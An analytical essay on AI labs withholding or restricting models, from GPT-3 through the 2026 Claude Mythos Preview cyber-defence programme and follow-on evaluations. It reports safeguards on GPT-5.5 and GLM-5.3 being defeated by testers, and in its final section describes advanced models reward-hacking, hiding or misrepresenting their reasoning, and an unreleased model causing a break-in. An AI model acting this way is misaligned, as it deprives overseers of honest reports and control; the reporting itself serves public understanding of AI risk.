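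EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. The second was still about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Having the weights was also less useful than it had been with GPT-2, because the hardware to run a model as large as GPT-3 would, by Leahy's estimate, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

| Date | Model | Comparison with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
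|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher | Better | Nobody outside the company |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | Much smaller | Anyone |
| May 2022 | Meta's OPT-175B | About equal | Researchers whom Meta approved |
| By July 2022 | BigScience's BLOOM | Similar in size and design | Anyone |

Researchers outside the large companies therefore waited almost two years for the weights of a comparable model, and the general public waited slightly longer. The wait for GPT-2 had been about six months.

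### What made GPT-3 spread

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, to see what helped or hindered their development. The main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right skills. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up development the most, followed by sponsored computing and then free software for training large models. Cottier based this ranking on interviews and his own judgement, and warned that many of his estimates were very uncertain.

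Publicity about a model's abilities is different from the attention that withholding it attracts. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) reports that interest in GPT-3 rose sharply only some time after the GPT-3 paper appeared, when people with access to the paid interface began posting demonstrations on Twitter. OpenAI had attracted this attention by letting people use the model.

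Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to eighteen months. He could not tell how much of the speed-up came from the paper, the later excitement or inside knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, told him that DeepMind had already begun building larger models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

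Releasing GPT-3's weights would probably not have prevented this. DeepMind and Google already had the money, data and engineers, but according to Cottier they lacked the insight that making language models much larger would bring such predictable gains. They could learn that from the paper whether or not they could download the model. Some researchers told OpenAI that the paper was the dangerous part for this reason. If OpenAI had published neither the paper nor its related work on scale, Cottier thought another laboratory would have needed about six more months to make the same discovery, again with a range of one to eighteen.

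Withholding the weights did provoke some copying. Cottier found two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, by EleutherAI and Meta, and both groups wanted researchers to have the weights. But he also counted nine comparable models that companies and their partners had developed before Meta's, using published research. None of these had widely available weights. Most of the groups that followed GPT-3 therefore wanted its abilities or the business it could bring, and would have had much the same reasons to build their own models if OpenAI had released the weights.

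Cottier also estimated that EleutherAI saved about a month by copying the training settings in OpenAI's paper, but lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code. Meta, which had more engineers, lost an estimated two weeks. The cost of computing was a much larger obstacle. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, well above the $5 million estimate that Shevlane cited, and that Meta's cost $1.7 million two years later, partly because chips had improved. Cameron had expected the cost of computing to protect GPT-3 for "a year, at best".

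On this evidence, withholding the weights kept GPT-3 from most outsiders for about two years, while publishing the results may have sped up OpenAI's strongest competitors by about six months. That outcome would suit a laboratory that mainly fears spammers, but one that fears a race between leading laboratories would have had more reason to withhold the paper.

### Delays that nobody announced

OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper without announcing that it was doing so. Cottier estimated the delay at four months. A staff member told Shevlane that delaying publication was one of the few things the company could do about the risks of advanced AI, but that it was stressful because another laboratory might publish first. OpenAI also wrote the paper to avoid causing excitement, and included a discussion of the model's weaknesses. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and described it publicly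 a year later. Cottier estimated that nine months of that wait were avoidable. He thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

MIRI went further. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its director, Nate Soares, publicly announced that most of its research would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release it. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported the policy within a week.

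Soares mainly worried that ideas for making AI safe might also make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones would. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating with upper and lower limits, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory eventually helped researchers invent modern machine learning. He thought MIRI should share its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them could do harm if they were like probability theory.

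He also expected secrecy to help the research. MIRI's staff had noticed that they shied away from ideas they might later regret publishing, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. They would also save the time they spent explaining half-formed ideas. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including trouble recruiting and raising money, less outside feedback and less benefit to other researchers, but he still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's work overall.

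Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Donors continued to support MIRI, which received more than $6 million that year and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. The loss of outside feedback is harder to assess. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an online essay, complains that in some areas "nobody really knows what they've tried and failed/succeeded at". Other researchers may therefore repeat MIRI's mistakes. MIRI has since moved most of its effort from technical research to communications and policy.

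When MIRI announced the policy, Clark told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences of such a step. It has generated very little, because nobody outside MIRI can judge whether the withheld work would have helped anyone build more powerful AI, so nobody can say whether withholding it delayed anything.

Leahy later turned to secrecy. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and that July it published a policy on hazardous information. Staff would class each project as secret, private or public, which determined who could know about it. Conjecture's reason was similar to MIRI's. It wanted to study advanced AI without helping others build it sooner. Under the policy, its researchers could ask fewer people for advice. The company still published some of its work, with a note that it had reviewed each post under the policy, but readers could not tell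 what it had withheld.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and quickly became the best-known company in the field. In March 2023, Anthropic opened Claude to customers and explained that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI, and that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had since narrowed. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and the public waited at most about six to eight months for a comparable chatbot.

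Even this restraint may have attracted attention. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped to hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Cottier suspected that news of unpublished models sometimes passes between people at rival laboratories. If the rumours did have this effect, the competitor best placed to act on the secret had heard about it while the public had not.

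### Why quiet restraint is hard to judge

Outsiders have little reason to copy a model they have never heard of. Gopher was still unannounced in the spring of 2021, so no student could set out to reproduce it, and the early Claude had no mystique to attract someone like Leahy. An AI company that has never announced a model also leaves no gap like the one Flerov noticed when fission papers disappeared from journals.

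But withholding something quietly also gives others no warning to prepare, unlike the publicity around Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and sets no example. Shlegeris could ask Leahy to respect OpenAI's delay only because both of them knew about it.

To measure the effect of a quiet delay, researchers need to know when it began, and usually only the company can tell them. Cottier could date Gopher because DeepMind's paper gave the date, but he had to estimate when OpenAI finished GPT-3. Companies are also more likely to describe restraint that reflects well on them, and outsiders may never hear of a model that a company withheld permanently.

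A company's motives for withholding a model are equally hard to check. From outside, a model withheld because of its dangers looks the same as one that is unfinished, too expensive to run or more valuable as a trade secret. Anthropic did not give its reasons for holding back Claude until it was about to start selling the model.

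## Restricting Claude Mythos Preview to defenders in 2026

Publishing dangerous research can help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe, who used the term "Goldilocks zone" to describe the attackers who gain most from a paper, also listed the conditions that determine which side gains more.

How much published research helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can find, understand and use the work. A paper that contains everything an attack requires helps more attackers than one that they still need money, equipment and skill to use. Research on defence can also help attackers, since someone who knows how a detector works can more easily avoid it.

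Defenders likewise gain little from a warning about something they already know, such as the only obvious way to misuse a technology. A warning is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses. Their gain also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how difficult or expensive it is to put in place. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but somebody has to change physical locks door by door.

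Software flaws meet most of these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, because that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so keeping it secret protects people less. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore saw a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

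In other fields, defenders can do less with knowledge of a danger. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in locks that share a master key, and wrote that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. There is no vaccine for HIV, so research on making a virus that is similarly hard to vaccinate against might help attackers much more than doctors. Blueprints for a uranium enrichment centrifuge do not help anyone build a better bunker against a nuclear attack.

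Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble these harder cases, because it often exploits social habits that people cannot easily change. Criminals had already used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot simply stop trusting familiar voices. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was an exception because its main danger was its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which defenders can patch.

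Installing a patch stops attackers from using a single flaw, but they could keep finding new ones with a model that anyone could use. Restricting access is meant to let defenders find and fix as many flaws as possible before attackers have a comparable model.

### The announcement of 7 April

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in security to its ability to understand and modify complex software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

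Anthropic kept the model out of its public products but, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, disclosed how well it worked. Its security testers wrote a long account of how the model finds, reproduces and patches real flaws. The company also released a system card, a detailed report on the model's abilities and safety tests, which included examples of work where the model fell short of Anthropic's own researchers.

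Anthropic gave access to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The launch partners were the cloud and software companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups working on the security of open-source software.

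Google was a partner even though it builds competing models, much as Szilard had wanted to share results with his rivals. But Anthropic was also selling access to the model, which participants could buy through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft for $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

Kaminsky's partners in 2008 knew which flaw to fix and had agreed on a date for the patch, but Glasswing's participants first had to find the flaws. The programme could succeed only if they also had the staff to fix them.

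### GPT-5.5 and the problem of cause

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it describes two kinds of test that it ran. One consists of separate puzzles in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The other, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

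Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

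On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports scores on the hardest puzzles of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 completed the network simulation in two of ten attempts. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available.

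OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the announcement led OpenAI to build a comparable model. Training a large model takes many weeks, and OpenAI also had to test GPT-5.5 and prepare it for release. The system card describes tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also took time.

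AISI's earlier measurements also show that AI models' security skills were improving quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that these skills were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI regarded the skills as a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Every leading laboratory wanted that progress anyway. The announcement might have changed when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but the test scores cannot show whether it did.

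The two models were also less evenly matched than they first appeared. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests into one index. It found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing participants received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent range 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These estimates are very uncertain, and some of the tests were too easy to separate the best models.

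AISI's own retest supports this. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

So the public had a model roughly equal to the early version within 23 days, but waited longer for one that matched the stronger version. By mid-August, AISI and CAISI had found four publicly released closed models that could complete The Last Ones. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. On this one test, the wait for a match was at most about four months.

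### Public models with safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and ban users. People with access to GPT-5.5 in April therefore could not necessarily use all its abilities for attacks. But AISI's testers found a way to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then strengthened them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

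By 12 June, within ten weeks of announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had made its own public release, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the model was at the top of the leaderboards for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Anthropic was therefore prepared to offer the public one of the most capable models in the world, provided it could block dangerous uses. This makes the restriction on Mythos Preview look more like the first stage of a release than an attempt to keep such abilities from the public for good.

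### How far behind the open-weight models were

Safeguards are much less effective on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once it is released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

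They found that the gap had narrowed. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on separate security tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. It was also cheaper to run than the models it matched. A full attempt at the simulation cost about $46, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

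These comparisons involved closed models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the results could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump in April. The first indication came in July from Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had completed The Last Ones once.

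| Model | Completions in ten attempts | Result reported in 2026 | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | April | Not released |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 30 April | Anyone, with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 | 13 May | Glasswing participants |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | By 12 August | Anyone, once Moonshot released the weights |

A single success can exaggerate how close Kimi K3 was. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models by then averaged 28.5. The institutes also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models managed it for an average of 20 flaws.

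Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a competitor's free model, but CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

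Epoch AI's newest figures suggest that Anthropic was slightly early in declaring the gap closed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's security index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the overall lag at six to seven months. In mid-October, more than six months after the announcement, the best open-weight model still scored a little below Mythos Preview. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and a five-point difference may matter little to a patient attacker.

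Most of that delay would have occurred without Project Glasswing. Anthropic does not normally release its models' weights, so the realistic alternative in April was a public release with safeguards, as OpenAI chose for GPT-5.5. Even then, someone who wanted an unsupervised model would have had to wait for Z.ai's model. The restriction itself kept the model from people who would have used it through Anthropic's service, including any attackers able to get past the safeguards. GPT-5.5 partly ended this protection within 23 days.

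Closed models kept improving as well. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the index in October. AISI also built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest so far, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. With their safeguards turned off, the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

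### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In public records, Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. It expected these counts to grow, because people often record a flaw some time after discovering it.

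Several participants were impressed. The browser maker Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that models of this class, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

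Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advantage was in exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. This ability also helps defenders, though less directly. If a model can show that a flaw is exploitable, software maintainers get fewer false alarms and can fix the worst flaws first. Maintainers are often short of time, so this may help them more than a longer list of flaws would.

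These figures count the flaws found and do not show how many were fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Google can pay engineers to fix what the model finds, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, much less than the value of the credits it offered for using the model.

A patch protects users only once they install it. On 29 October Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Easy patching gives software defenders less of an advantage if attackers can learn from a fix faster than its makers can deliver it. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could treat that advantage as lasting.

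Restricted access gave defenders a long list of flaws to repair, but it is uncertain how many they repaired in time. If Anthropic alone had extended the restriction, defenders would not have gained much more time, because its competitors were releasing similar models on their own schedules.

### Rivals and governments

Anthropic's warning had little visible effect on what rivals built. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public within weeks, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. OpenAI did not defer to Anthropic the way Hugging Face and AI21 Labs had deferred to OpenAI over GPT-2. It did run a programme called Daybreak, which Epoch AI counted alongside Glasswing as spending on the search for flaws. Daybreak looks like an imitation of Glasswing, but a company with a similar model would have had good reason to offer such a programme anyway.

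Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. This two-week head start was a mild form of restricted access. Google could have been following Anthropic's example, but companies also use limited releases to find faults and manage demand.

The figures do not show open-weight models catching up with closed ones faster after Mythos Preview was announced, as might have happened if the announcement had set off a rush to copy it. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months in October was no shorter than the four to seven months that AISI had measured using older closed models. The two groups use different tests, and Epoch AI appears to count back from October instead of comparing release dates, so these differences could hide a small acceleration. But Z.ai was already releasing one model after another, and GLM-5.3 looks like the next in that series.

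Mythos Preview was also too expensive for someone like Leahy to reproduce as a challenge. The closest equivalent to his project came from AISLE, a security start-up, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for it, so this was at best a partial replication. It still showed that people could start looking for flaws without waiting for access.

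AISI wrote that the jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings to prepare for a changed threat. The British National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defence. AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, before its weights were due to be released. The White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

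These reactions may have been caused more by what the models could do than by Anthropic's decision to withhold one of them. Alongside Mythos Preview, AISI named GPT-5.5, which was on general release. Still, a company that refuses to sell its best product gives officials unusually strong evidence that it believes its own warning. The American framework shows a limit of that signal, because officials reviewed companies that were already willing to hold models back, while the process did not cover models that nobody could withdraw after release.

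### Marketing or a real danger

Critics of OpenAI had called its caution over GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and Anthropic faced the same charge. The Decoder thought AISI's results for GPT-5.5 suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. It also mentioned that Anthropic might have restricted the launch because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, in which case a shortage would have looked like a decision made on principle.

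Anthropic may plausibly have restricted the model to save computing power, but the evidence does not settle the question. Giving away up to $100 million of usage counts against this explanation, though some fifty organisations still use far less computing power than the general public would. Anthropic could also have wanted both to save computing power and to prevent misuse. The announcement certainly drew attention to its product, and setting a high price for a model that most customers could not buy may have helped Anthropic's reputation.

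Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the danger had been exaggerated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reprinted his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but that these would have accelerated existing trends. As evidence, he cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same threshold. By his account, little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

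He was answering strong predictions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Lambert thought this language had led American officials to see the model as a weapon.

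A rush of disclosures, which some people called Black October, then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. Lambert largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it. He accepted that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

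His argument from GLM-5.3 has the same weakness as the evidence on GPT-2. Defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for about five months when GLM-5.3 appeared, so the calm that followed does not show what would have happened if criminals had had the weights in April. But the head start may not be the main reason for the calm. The critical flaws that came to light in October suggest that attackers still had many flaws to exploit in September, so something else probably limited the damage as well. Lambert pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, which usually needs several other things to go right.

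The events of that autumn fit a position between the two sides, since the harm was serious but well short of the disaster some had feared. Lambert expected the number of recorded flaws to keep rising for a long time, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. But he thought the chaos had so far been confined to companies running large digital products.

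The evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance is stronger than the evidence that withholding it prevented a catastrophe. In both AISI's retest and Epoch AI's index, the April version was clearly better than its competitors at carrying out attacks, and neither assessment relied on Anthropic's description of its own product. Epoch AI, which set out to test whether the claims were hype, concluded that wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. That wide availability had largely come about by the autumn.

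### The debate over releasing stronger models

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate at both companies that went well beyond Project Glasswing. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described employees who no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies permanently, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

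The employees' reasons differed from Anthropic's in April. Mythos Preview was dangerous mainly because of what people might do with it, so limiting who could use it was a sensible precaution. The employees were now also worried about controlling the models themselves. Training rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models had become better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

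Keeping such a model inside a company protects the public from its misuse, but the company's own staff still run it. Mills reported that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

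Permanent restriction would also change what outsiders could learn. Anthropic and OpenAI had already advertised the power of their unreleased models. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with a research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Competitors could tell from these results that much stronger models were possible, but security teams outside the companies had no model to test or defend themselves with. Mills described a proposal to offer outside access only through products for particular kinds of work, such as science or mathematics.

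Senior people at both companies had already discussed such risks publicly. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making its models behave as intended, quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

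Both companies told Mills they might move more slowly. OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the main training run, to allow for more security. Delaying training goes further than Project Glasswing did, because it also keeps the model from the company's own staff for a time.
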